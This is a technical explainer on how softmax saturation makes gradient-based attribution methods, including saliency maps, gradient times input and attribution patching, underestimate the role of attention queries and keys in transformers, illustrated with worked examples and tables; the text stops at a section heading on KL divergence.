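# Softmax Saturation and the Failure of Gradient-Based Attribution in Neural Networks

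## Softmax, gradients and attribution

The softmax function turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. Classifiers use it to convert scores into probabilities, and transformers, the architecture behind current language models, also use it in every attention head. Attribution assigns each part of a network's input, or each of its internal components, a number for how much it contributed to an output. Many of the attribution methods that need the least compute rely on gradients, which measure how fast an output changes as an input or internal value changes.

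A softmax is *saturated* when one input score is so far above the rest that small changes to the scores barely change the weights. Gradients taken through a saturated softmax are close to zero even when the scores determined the output, so a gradient-based attribution method can assign almost no importance to the computation that produced the output.

### The softmax and its two places in a transformer

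For scores $z_1,\dots,z_n$, the softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the total:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}.$$

Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Scores of 102, 101 and 100 give the same weights, because the common factor of e^100 cancels. Only the differences between scores matter. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) applies this to attribution and points out that an input that raises every score by the same amount contributes nothing to the weights. With two scores, the first weight depends only on how far the first score exceeds the second. It is about 0.73 for a difference of 1, 0.95 for a difference of 3, and 0.99995 for a difference of 10.

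A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its last linear layer produces one score, a *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Image classifiers commonly end the same way, with one logit per class.

The other softmax sits inside attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the text. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, build it from three kinds of vector. An attention head computes a *query* vector for the position it is updating, and a *key* vector and a *value* vector for every position it can draw on. The dot product of the query with a key, divided by the square root of the key's length $d_k$, is the *attention score* for that position. A softmax over the scores gives the *attention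 weights*, and the head's output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. For all queries at once, stacked as rows of matrices, this is

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

The original transformer divides the dot product of each query and key by $\sqrt{d_k}$ to counteract softmax saturation. If the entries of the query and key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so with the model's 64-dimensional keys its standard deviation is 8. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that dot products of this size push the softmax into regions with "extremely small gradients". Dividing the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps their standard deviation at 1 only under that assumption about queries and keys. Training can make both larger, so a trained head can still have scores far enough apart to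 saturate the softmax.

The output softmax is the last step, so an analyst can stop just before it and explain a logit, or a *logit difference* (the logit of one answer minus the logit of another). The attention softmax is in the middle of the network, so any derivative from the output back to a head's queries or keys has to pass through it, while the derivative for the head's values does not.

The smallest attention head that shows the effect has two positions. In this example, their attention scores are 10 and 0, and their values are the scalars 1 and 0. The attention weights are then 0.99995 and 0.00005, and the output is 0.99995.

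### Gradients, saliency and gradient times input

The derivative of an output $f$ with respect to one input $x_i$, written $\partial f/\partial x_i$, is the rate at which $f$ changes as $x_i$ changes and everything else stays fixed. The *gradient* $\nabla f$ is the list of these derivatives for all the inputs. A network is a long composition of simple functions, and the *chain rule* gives the derivative of a composition: if $f$ depends on $y$ and $y$ depends on $x$, then

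$$\frac{df}{dx}=\frac{df}{dy}\cdot\frac{dy}{dx}.$$

Usually many paths lead from an input to the output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the derivative in that case as a sum over the paths, where each term is the product of the derivatives along one path. Software computes this sum by working backwards from the output. A single *backward pass* yields the derivative of one output with respect to every input and every internal value, and takes about as much computation as a few ordinary runs of the network (*forward passes*). This efficiency explains much of the appeal of gradients for attribution.

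Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the gradient to rank the pixels of an image. In a linear score, $S(x)=w^{\top}x+b$, the size of each weight is a natural measure of how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function whose weights are the gradient at that image. They took the absolute value of the derivative for each pixel (the largest across the three colour channels, for a colour image) and displayed the result as a *saliency map*. *Saliency* here means attribution by the raw gradient. Combined with a colour-segmentation step, the maps located objects in the 2013 ImageNet challenge with 46.4% error, using a network trained only on image labels. The winning entry, which did not work under that restriction, had 29.9% error. The idea is still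 standard teaching, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) defines a saliency map in the same way.

*Gradient times input* multiplies each derivative by the value of the input, or more generally by its distance from a *baseline* $\bar x$, a reference input that stands for the feature's absence:

$$R_i=(x_i-\bar x_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

Shrikumar and colleagues describe this as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to a baseline of zero.

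For a linear model both quantities are exact. The derivative of $f(x)=w^{\top}x+b$ with respect to $x_i$ is $w_i$ everywhere, so saliency recovers the true coefficient no matter where one measures it. And since

$$f(x)-f(\bar x)=\sum_i w_i\,(x_i-\bar x_i),$$

each term of gradient times input is precisely the amount by which the output would fall if that one feature went back to its baseline. The terms also sum to the whole difference, a property known as *completeness*. Ancona and colleagues prove that on linear models gradient times input coincides with several more elaborate methods, including integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from the baseline to the input.

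Two attributions can both be exact without being interchangeable. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts capital in ten years from two investments, $C=1.05\,x_1+10\,x_2$. Saliency ranks the second investment far higher because each extra dollar there returns nearly ten times as much. If the investor has put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second, gradient times input attributes \$105,000 of the final \$115,000 to the first investment and \$10,000 to the second, which reverses the ranking. Saliency is useful for deciding where to put the next dollar, and gradient times input for explaining where the predicted capital comes from.

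Gradient times input equals the effect of removing a feature in linear models, but this equality need not hold in nonlinear ones. Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows that for deep ReLU networks without bias terms, gradient times input sums exactly to the output. However, the individual terms can still differ from the effects of removing each feature. For example, $f=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2)$ at $x_1=2$, $x_2=1$ has an output of 1 and attributions of 2 and −1, which sum correctly. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 1, not by 2, because the output stays at zero once $x_1$ falls below 1.

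### Activation patching and attribution patching

The same questions arise for components inside a network, such as an attention head, a single neuron, or one query vector at one position. One way to test such a component is to delete it by setting its value (its *activation*) to zero and observe how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain why this test is imprecise. A model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" also represents that the text is English and that the sentence states a location, and deleting a component that serves any of these purposes will disturb the answer.

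*Activation patching* substitutes a value from another run instead. The analyst picks two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" (the *clean input*, the one to explain) and "The Louvre is in" (the *corrupted input*, which leads to a different answer). The analyst runs the model on the corrupted prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the clean prompt, overwriting one component's activation with the saved value and recomputing everything after that component. The change in the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" measures what the component contributed to this distinction. Repeating the run for each component of interest shows where the model handles the landmark. If the second prompt were instead an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt, the same procedure would locate the components that handle the language. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in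 Language Models* (2023) recommends measuring the logit difference, partly because it can reveal components that push the output away from the right answer.

In symbols, let $M$ be the measured quantity as a function of one component's activation, $a$ the activation in the run that receives the patch, and $a'$ its value on the other input, with $\delta=a'-a$. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the effect of the patch as

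$$\Delta=M(a+\delta)-M(a).$$

This is the true effect of only one particular replacement. Copying corrupted values into the clean run shows which components were necessary for the answer, while copying clean values into the corrupted run shows which are sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two sets of components can differ. If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, corrupting one at a time has no effect, so both look irrelevant. This failure does not involve a gradient, and a better estimate of $\Delta$ would not fix it.

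Activation patching is slow because it needs one forward pass per component. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Testing them all for a single pair of prompts would take about a month at a thousand forward passes a second. The number of passes grows as $nk$ for $n$ inputs and $k$ components (*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, 2025).

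*Attribution patching*, a technique that Kramár and colleagues credit to Neel Nanda, replaces all those reruns with a linear estimate:

$$\hat\Delta=\nabla_a M(a)\cdot\delta.$$

Two forward passes give the activations on the two inputs, and one backward pass gives the gradient for every component. Each estimate then takes only a multiplication and a sum, so the number of passes grows only with $n$. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applies the same formula to the connections between components to find a *circuit*, a subset of the model said to carry out a task. Apart from the sign, attribution patching is gradient times input, with an internal activation in place of the input and its value on the other prompt in place of the baseline. It therefore has the same problems as gradient times input on a curved function. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting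 Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, describe the trade-off as one backward pass for all the components in exchange for an estimate that misses the curvature over a patch of finite size.

In practice the two techniques work in sequence. Kramár and colleagues propose ranking all components by the estimate and then testing the highest-ranked ones with real patches. An overestimate wastes one run, but an underestimate is worse because a component whose estimate is near zero never reaches the exact test. Kramár and colleagues found that queries and keys feeding saturated attention are prone to such underestimates.

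### Local sensitivity and counterfactual effect

A component's *local sensitivity* is easily confused with its *counterfactual effect*. Local sensitivity is how the output responds to a tiny change in the component, and the gradient measures this by definition. Activation patching measures the counterfactual effect, which is how the output would differ if the component had taken some other, specified value.

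Ancona and colleagues make the same distinction between "local" and "global" attribution methods, and *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) adopts it. The labels are confusing because other writers, such as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, use "global" for explanations of a whole model rather than a single prediction. Ancona and colleagues add that the two tasks converge only when the model is linear. In a linear model, multiplying the slope by the size of the change converts the local answer into the global one, but the two can still rank the inputs differently, as their own investment example shows.

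In an image, the pixels with the largest gradients may not be the ones that led the network to its label. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, discuss a photograph that a network correctly labels "rooster", although yellow flowers cover part of the bird. Saliency would pick out the flowers, because changing those pixels to show more of the rooster would raise the score, but the label plainly comes from the red comb and wattle. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, tested this directly on a photograph that a network labelled "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938. Most of the high-gradient pixels lay to the left of the camera or above it, and blacking out those regions raised the score slightly, to 0.9966. Further examples in the paper show the same mismatch.

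Measuring a counterfactual effect requires choosing a replacement value. A black pixel, a zero and the activation from a different prompt are all defensible choices, and they can give different answers. Once the value is chosen, one forward pass is enough to check whether an estimate of the effect of a single replacement is correct.

The two-position head shows how large the error can be. Suppose the quantity to explain is the head's own output. At a first score of 10, the slope of the output with respect to that score is about 0.000045. If the score falls to 9.9, the slope predicts a drop of 0.0000045, close to the actual drop of 0.0000048. Now suppose the first score is 0 on the corrupted input, so patching changes it from 10 to 0. The attention weights become equal and the output drops from 0.99995 to 0.5. Attribution patching, with the gradient taken at 10, predicts a drop of 0.00045,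 about 1,100 times too small. The derivative is correct and useful for checking whether slight noise in the score could upset this head. The error comes from multiplying it by the change of 10, which is valid only if the slope stays the same all the way from 10 to 0.

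## Why the softmax derivative vanishes and what the chain rule then loses

The slope of 0.000045 in the two-position head follows from a general formula. Every derivative of a softmax is a product of its weights, and when one weight is close to one, each product has a factor close to zero. The chain rule multiplies that factor into every path back through the softmax. In an attention head, the gradient on the queries and keys therefore vanishes, but the gradient on the values does not.

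### The derivative of the softmax

Write each weight as $p_i=e^{z_i}/S$, where $S=\sum_k e^{z_k}$. Raising one score $z_j$ always raises the total $S$. For the weight that belongs to this score, the numerator grows too, and the quotient rule gives

$$\frac{\partial p_j}{\partial z_j}=\frac{e^{z_j}S-e^{z_j}e^{z_j}}{S^2}=p_j-p_j^2=p_j(1-p_j).$$

For any other weight only the total changes, so

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_j}=\frac{0-e^{z_i}e^{z_j}}{S^2}=-p_i\,p_j\qquad(i\neq j).$$

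The matrix that holds all these derivatives is the *Jacobian* of the softmax, or $J=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}$ in matrix notation. At scores of 2, 1 and 0, where the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, it is

$$J\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.22&-0.16&-0.06\\-0.16&0.18&-0.02\\-0.06&-0.02&0.08\end{pmatrix}.$$

Raising the first score by 0.1 therefore adds about 0.022 to the first weight and subtracts about 0.016 from the second and 0.006 from the third. Each row sums to zero because adding the same amount to every score does not change the weights.

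Now let one weight approach one, say $p_1=1-\varepsilon$. The other weights sum to $\varepsilon$, so each is at most $\varepsilon$. The first diagonal entry is $(1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon$, and every other entry has at least one of the small weights as a factor, so no entry of the matrix exceeds $\varepsilon$ in absolute value. This includes the entries for the largest score, so even the position that receives almost all the attention has almost no gradient on its score.

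*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) contains an identity that makes this intuitive. If we assign a number $v_i$ to each position and draw a position at random with probabilities $p_i$, then $v^{\top}Jv$ is the variance of the number drawn. If one position has probability 0.99995, the draw almost always returns the same number, so the variance is close to zero whatever the numbers are.

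How fast this happens depends on the gap between the top score and the others. *Echo* (2026) proves that the Jacobian can stretch a small change in the scores by a factor of at most $2(1-m)$, where $m$ is the largest weight. If the top score exceeds each of the other $T-1$ scores by at least $\Delta$, then, as Yoshihara (2026), in *Different Layers, Different Manifolds*, notes,

$$1-m\le (T-1)\,e^{-\Delta}.$$

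The derivative therefore decays exponentially with the gap, but it also depends on the number of competing positions. With two positions and a gap of 10, the lower-scoring position has a weight of 0.000045, and the derivative $p(1-p)$ is about the same. With 1,000 positions, 999 of them tied at 10 below the top score, the top weight is only 0.957 and its derivative is 0.042, about 900 times larger. The gap would have to be about 17 to reach the same saturation as in the two-position case. The largest weight is therefore a better test for saturation than a threshold on raw score gaps.

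Counting small weights is also a poor test of saturation. *LASER* (Duvvuri and Dhillon, 2024) reports that about 80% of the attention weights in a language model with 2.2 billion parameters were below 0.001 during training, and about 20% were below 0.0000001. The derivatives for most individual scores were therefore small. But with a thousand positions the average weight is only 0.001, and a row can contain hundreds of negligible weights alongside two weights of one half, which is the state in which a softmax is most sensitive. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that a small change in the scores changes the weights by at most half as much, and that two equal weights come arbitrarily close to this limit. When Nair perturbed the attention scores of the language models GPT-2 and Qwen3-8B, the largest ratios of weight change to score change on one set of prompts were 0.4999 and 0.4995.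 These are maxima over many heads and prompts, so they show that trained models contain some highly sensitive rows, but not how common saturated rows are.

Yoshihara's experiments illustrate how training can produce large gaps. He trained small GPT-2 models under different constraints on their weight matrices. One held the query and key matrices to a fixed scale, and the other let them grow. Both runs that let the matrices grow became unstable after the matrices' largest singular value (the most they can stretch a vector) exploded. Yoshihara attributes the instability to larger matrices producing larger scores, which saturated the softmax and cut off the gradient. The first step is well supported, but he did not measure the scores or the gradients directly, and the runs used a single random seed, so saturation is a plausible but unproven cause of the instability.

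### Two scores and the sigmoid

With two scores the softmax has only one degree of freedom, the gap $\Delta=z_1-z_2$. Dividing numerator and denominator by $e^{z_1}$ gives

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}=\sigma(\Delta),$$

which is the *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and is flat at both ends. Its slope is $p(1-p)$. Differentiating $p-p^2$ once more gives the curvature,

$$\frac{d^2p}{d\Delta^2}=p(1-p)(1-2p).$$

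| Gap $\Delta$ | Larger weight $p$ | Slope $p(1-p)$ | Curvature $p(1-p)(1-2p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | −0.080 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0066 | −0.0066 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | −0.000045 |

Once the gap exceeds about 4, each further unit divides the slope by nearly $e$, or about 2.7. The curvature shrinks at the same rate because it equals the slope times $1-2p$, which approaches −1.

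This makes the problem hard to detect locally. At a gap of 10, the slope and curvature are both close to zero, as they would be for a constant function, so there is no large curvature to indicate that the slope is about to change. Higher derivatives do not help much either, because each is also roughly $e^{-\Delta}$ in size when the gap is large. The steep part of the curve is several units away, and a handful of derivatives measured on the plateau contains very little usable information about it.

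The sigmoid is more than a toy case. As Kramár and colleagues point out, the softmax turns into a sigmoid whenever only one key varies. If every other score in the row stays fixed, the weight on position $j$ is

$$A_j=\sigma\Big(s_j-\log\sum_{k\neq j}e^{s_k}\Big),$$

where $s_j$ is its attention score. The table therefore applies to a row of any length, provided that the gap is the distance from $s_j$ to the logarithm of the competitors' summed exponentials. For 999 competitors at zero that logarithm is 6.9, which is why a raw gap of 10 behaved like a gap of 3.1 in the 1,000-position row above. Changing a query is more complicated because it moves every score in the row at once, and one then needs the full Jacobian.

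In exact arithmetic, the slope $p(1-p)$ never reaches zero, because a softmax gives every position a weight strictly between 0 and 1. Rounding can make the slope zero. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning, the largest number below 1 is about 0.996, so a weight of 0.99995 rounds to exactly 1. If the software computes the backward pass from weights stored in this format, the slope is exactly zero, and later rescaling cannot recover it.

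### The gradient inside an attention head

Let $M$ be the quantity to explain, such as a logit difference. At one position, a head with attention weights $A_j$ and values $v_j$ has output $o=\sum_j A_jv_j$. The *upstream gradient* $g=\nabla_o M$ measures how $M$ responds to the head's output, and backpropagation has already computed it by the time it reaches the head.

The output is a weighted sum, so the derivatives with respect to its two ingredients are simple:

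$$\nabla_{v_j}M=A_j\,g,\qquad \frac{\partial M}{\partial A_j}=g\cdot v_j.$$

*Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) derives the same pair of formulas for the training loss. Neither of them involves the derivative of the softmax. In particular, the gradient on an attention weight can be large however saturated the head is. The trouble starts one step further back, at the scores. A score affects $M$ through all the weights in its row, and summing over them gives

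$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial s_j}=\sum_i (g\cdot v_i)\,\frac{\partial A_i}{\partial s_j}
=A_j\Big(g\cdot v_j-\sum_i A_i\,g\cdot v_i\Big)=A_j\;g\cdot(v_j-o).$$

Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, prove this identity and carry it back to the query and keys. Since $s_j=q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}$, the chain rule gives, for this one query,

$$\nabla_qM=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_j A_j\,g\cdot(v_j-o)\,k_j,\qquad
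\nabla_{k_j}M=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,A_j\,g\cdot(v_j-o)\,q.$$

The score gradient has two factors that can make it small. One is $A_j$, the share of attention that position $j$ receives. The other is $v_j-o$, the difference between that position's value and what the head already outputs. If position 1 has nearly all the weight, then $o$ is nearly equal to $v_1$, and the second factor removes the gradient on the first score. For every other position the values may differ greatly from $o$, but $A_j$ is close to zero. So all the score gradients in the row vanish together, though for different reasons. (The second factor also vanishes without any dominant score if the attended positions hold the same value, a separate problem that Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *GIM*, analyse.)

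Every term in the query and key gradients contains one of these score gradients, so the gradient through the whole query-key pathway vanishes with them. Larger queries and keys do not compensate, because they multiply these score gradients but also widen the gap between the scores. Doubling the query's length doubles the multiplier, but it also doubles the gap, which roughly squares an already tiny decay factor.

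In the value pathway, by contrast, the gradient at the dominant position is $A_1g$, which is practically all of $g$. The gradient at the other positions is close to zero, which is correct because replacing those values would change little if the attention weights stayed the same. With the weights fixed, the head's output is linear in its values, so a gradient estimate of a value patch has no error until the signal leaves the head.

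A vanished query gradient can also be correct. In a language model that reads from left to right, the first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is exactly 1 and, as Chen and colleagues note, the gradient on its query is exactly 0. This is correct because no other query could make the head attend elsewhere. In a saturated row, a different query could make the head attend to another position. The gradient is nearly the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires a finite change to the query.

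Chen and colleagues also measured the query, key and value gradients separately, in models they trained themselves and in pretrained models such as Llama-3.1-8B. The key gradients peaked sharply at the first token, and the value gradients even more so, while the query gradients were fairly flat along the text. The value formula explains much of the peak. The first token is often an *attention sink*, a token that many later positions attend to heavily, and each of those positions sends back its own upstream gradient in proportion to its attention weight. These are gradients of the training loss, averaged over layers, so they do not isolate saturated heads, but they show that key gradients in real models are far from uniformly zero. A key receives a contribution from every position that can attend to it and loses only those from saturated rows.

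Most of the literature on this effect concerns training, where a vanishing gradient slows learning. *Eureka-Moments in Transformers* (2023) traces the vanishing gradient to the query and key weight matrices, and *Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025) and Duvvuri and Dhillon propose modified forms of attention with larger gradients. These modifications are of little use for explaining an existing model, because changing its attention changes what it computes. During training, a small gradient on a query correctly implies that a small update to the query would have little effect. But an analyst who treats the same gradient as a measure of importance will conclude that the query did not matter, which does not follow.

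### What was moved, and why the head attended there

In an attention head, the queries and keys select positions, and the values carry the information that the head copies from those positions. When the softmax is saturated, the gradient reflects the effect of the values but almost none of the effect of the queries and keys.

*Indirect object identification*, a common test case in this field, illustrates the problem. A model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The corrupted input replaces the second "John" with "Mary", so the right answer becomes "John". Suppose that one head at the last position finds the name that occurs only once and copies it to the output, and that its attention is saturated on both prompts.

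The two prompts are identical up to the word that changes, and the model reads from left to right. The keys and values at the first "Mary" and the first "John" are therefore exactly the same in both runs. What differs at the last position is the head's query, which earlier components have built from the information about which name occurs twice. Attribution patching then gives the following results:

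- The head's output gets a large estimate, $g\cdot(o'-o)$, since this calculation does not pass through the softmax.
- The values at the two names get zero, which is correct because patching them changes nothing.
- The query gets almost zero, although patching it would switch the head from one name to the other.

An analyst would conclude that the head matters but find hardly anything upstream that explains its behaviour. The analyst would miss the components that identify the repeated name, which is the interesting part of the task.

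Several recent methods try to explain why attention heads attend to the positions they do. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds the results to graphs of how a model reached its output. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) looks for the signals from earlier components that cause a head to attend to a particular token.

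Explaining the attention score instead of the weight avoids saturation, because the score is linear in the query when the keys stay fixed. But Franco and colleagues argue that a signal matters only if it raises a score relative to the competing scores. A component that adds 5 to every score in the row has a large effect on each score but no effect on attention. Their earlier method used a linear substitute for attention and picked up spurious components as a result. After they evaluated the softmax explicitly and defined the candidate signals more narrowly, the average circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small shrank from 205 components to 85. They made both changes together, so these totals do not show how much each contributed.

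### Residual connections and wrong rankings

If every path from an early component to the output ran through a saturated softmax, the gradient would be close to zero everywhere and nobody would trust it. Transformers rarely fail this visibly. Each attention layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it, an arrangement called a *residual connection*. *Echo* writes the derivative of such a block as

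$$J_{\text{block}}=I+J_{\text{branch}},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and the branch is the attention computation itself. When $J_{\text{branch}}$ loses its query-key part, the identity remains and passes the gradient straight through. In the measurements by Chen and colleagues, the size of the gradient usually changed little from one side of an attention layer to the other.

An early component therefore nearly always has some gradient, which comes from the paths that don't pass through a saturated softmax. The attributions look ordinary, but they can rank components in the wrong order. Suppose component C has a direct effect of −0.05 on the output and a further effect of −0.5 through the query of a saturated head, while component D has only a direct effect of −0.1. If the rest of the model is linear, the gradient estimate is about −0.05 for C and −0.1 for D. D is then ranked as twice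 as important as C, although C's true effect is more than five times as large as D's.

The error also compounds with depth. If a component influences the query of one saturated head, and that head's output feeds into the query of another, the chain rule multiplies two small factors. If each is 0.000045, their product is about 0.000000002. This makes it especially hard to use gradients to find chains of heads in which one head influences where the next one attends.

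### The two-position example in full

In the two-position head, with scores of 10 and 0 and values of 1 and 0, the quantity to explain is the head's own output, so the upstream gradient is 1. The formula for the score gradient then gives

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial s_1}=A_1(v_1-o)=0.9999546\times 0.0000454\approx 0.0000454.$$

Multiplying this derivative by the change of −10 gives the estimate of −0.00045, but the true effect is −0.49995. If the patch had instead changed the first value from 1 to 0, the estimate would have been −0.99995, exactly equal to the true effect.

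How badly the estimate fails depends on where the first score starts. In each row of this table the patch sets it to 0:

| First score before the patch | True change | Gradient estimate | True change ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.381 | −0.210 | 1.8 |
| 5 | −0.493 | −0.033 | 15 |
| 10 | −0.49995 | −0.00045 | 1,100 |

Between the last two rows, the true effect hardly changes, but the estimate falls by a factor of about 73. The more decisively the head selects the first position, the smaller the gradient-based attribution to the score that caused the selection. This happens because lowering the score from 10 to 5 reduces the output by only 0.0066. The remaining 0.4933 of the drop occurs between 5 and 0, a range about which the gradient at 10 provides no information.

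Taking the gradient on the corrupted input does not solve the problem. At a score of 0 the slope is 0.25, which predicts a change of 2.5 for a patch from 0 to 10. This is five times too large, and more than the output of this head could ever change. In other cases both inputs saturate the head, as in the example with the two names, where attention moves entirely from one name to the other. In the two-position head, the equivalent is a patch that swaps the scores, from 10 and 0 to 0 and 10. The output falls from 0.99995 to 0.00005, almost the largest change possible, but the gradient predicts a change of −0.0009. On the other input, it predicts +0.0009 for the reverse patch. Both predictions are again about 1,100 times too small. Averaging the slopes at the two ends gives the same wrong answer, because the curve is flat at both ends and rises between them.

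## Saturation at the output: probabilities, logits and the choice of target

Saturation harms gradient attribution less in the output softmax than in the softmax inside an attention head. Every path from an input to an answer's probability passes through the output softmax, so saturation there shrinks the whole gradient by a single factor. In an attention head, it shrinks only the gradient that flows through the queries and keys, which is how wrong rankings arise. Explaining logits instead of probabilities avoids the output softmax, but it has its own problems, and in deep networks it removes only part of the flatness.

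### The gradient of a probability

Let $p_t$ be the probability of the answer $t$, and let the gradient be taken with respect to an input or an internal activation. The chain rule and the softmax derivatives give

$$\nabla p_t=p_t(1-p_t)\,\nabla z_t-\sum_{s\neq t}p_t\,p_s\,\nabla z_s.$$

The probabilities of the rival answers sum to $1-p_t$. Dividing each of them by this total gives weights $\alpha_s=p_s/(1-p_t)$ that sum to one, the same weights that a softmax over the rivals alone would produce. Substituting $p_s=(1-p_t)\,\alpha_s$ gives

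$$\nabla p_t=p_t(1-p_t)\Big[\nabla z_t-\sum_{s\neq t}\alpha_s\nabla z_s\Big].$$

*Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) calls the bracket a *weighted contrast*. It is the gradient of the answer's logit minus a weighted average of the other answers' logit gradients, with more weight on the likelier answers. With only two answers, it is the gradient of the difference between their logits.

Suppose the logits are 2, 1 and 0, and their derivatives with respect to a feature are 3, 2 and 1. The other two classes have weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the weighted average of their logit derivatives is 1.73 and the bracket is 3 − 1.73 = 1.27. The factor in front is 0.22, which makes the derivative of the first class's probability 0.28. If the first logit rises to 12 and everything else stays the same, the bracket is still 1.27, but the factor falls to 0.000023 and the derivative to 0.000029.

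The bracket is also the gradient of the *log-odds*, $\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}=z_t-\log\sum_{s\neq t}e^{z_s}$. The gradient of the log probability is the same bracket multiplied by $(1-p_t)$. The gradients of the probability, log probability and log-odds are therefore parallel at any given input.

### When the common factor matters

For a single input, the factor multiplies the attribution of every pixel, token or component equally, so their ranking doesn't change and a heatmap rescaled for display looks the same. In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas saw this with Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of a convolutional layer by their average gradients. They could barely tell the heatmaps for probability and log probability apart.

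An average of probability gradients over a dataset, by contrast, is in effect an average over the prompts on which the model is unsure. Suppose component A has a bracket of 1 on a prompt where the model is undecided between two answers, component B has a bracket of 1 on a prompt where the logit gap is 10, and neither affects the other's prompt. Averaged over both prompts, A's attribution to the probability is about 5,500 times larger than B's, although the two contribute equally in logits. Similarly, a fixed threshold for "important" components can keep dozens of them on an uncertain prompt and none on a confident one.

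Log probability does not help with confident prompts, but it remains in use. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the log probability of the correct answer as the target for attribution patching and computes the gradient on the clean input. The same problem affects training-data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) shows that the gradient of the usual loss, $-\log p_t$, carries the factor $1-p_t$, so tokens that the model predicts confidently contribute little to it. The paper's alternative is the negative log-odds, whose gradient with respect to the logits stays away from zero at any confidence. The gradient with respect to the model's parameters can still be small if the logits barely depend on them.

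Rounding can damage the ranking as well. Written out in full, the gradient of the log probability is

$$\nabla\log p_t=(1-p_t)\,\nabla z_t-\sum_{s\neq t}p_s\,\nabla z_s.$$

*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports that standard software rounds the first coefficient to exactly zero once the logit margin exceeds about 5.5 in bfloat16, 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic and 36.7 in 64-bit arithmetic. These formats can still store the rivals' coefficients, which are close to zero. The computed gradient can therefore lose the answer's term and keep the rivals' terms. It looks like an ordinary small gradient, but it can rank the inputs differently from the true gradient.

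### Choosing a target

With two answers, the derivative of each target with respect to the correct answer's logit depends on the gap as follows:

| Target | Gap of −10 | Gap of 0 | Gap of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.000045 | 0.25 | 0.000045 |
| Log probability | 0.99995 | 0.5 | 0.000045 |
| Logit difference | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An answer's probability barely changes with its logit when the probability is near 0 or 1, while its log probability flattens only near 1. Log probability therefore works as the target for gradients taken on a corrupted input, where the correct answer has a low probability. When the model is confident in the correct answer on a clean input, log probability is no better than probability.

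Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most because it matches the way a transformer computes its output. Each component adds a vector to a running total, and the logits are a linear function of that total apart from a normalisation step. A component can therefore easily add a fixed amount to the logit difference, but it can't directly add a fixed amount of probability. Adding 2 to a token's logit might raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the other components' contributions.

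Saturation at the output also affects exact activation patching, which uses no gradients. Suppose the correct answer has log-odds of −5 on the corrupted input, a probability of 0.7%. A patch that raises the log-odds by 3 adds 11 percentage points, while one that lowers them by 3 removes only 0.6. Measured in probability, the second patch looks about 18 times less important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* measured how strongly patching effects concentrate on the subject's last token during factual recall in GPT-2 XL. When the corrupted prompt named a different subject, the paper's ratio for this concentration was 4.33 with probability as the target and 1.22 with the logit difference.

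### Why KL divergence has no gradient at the clean input

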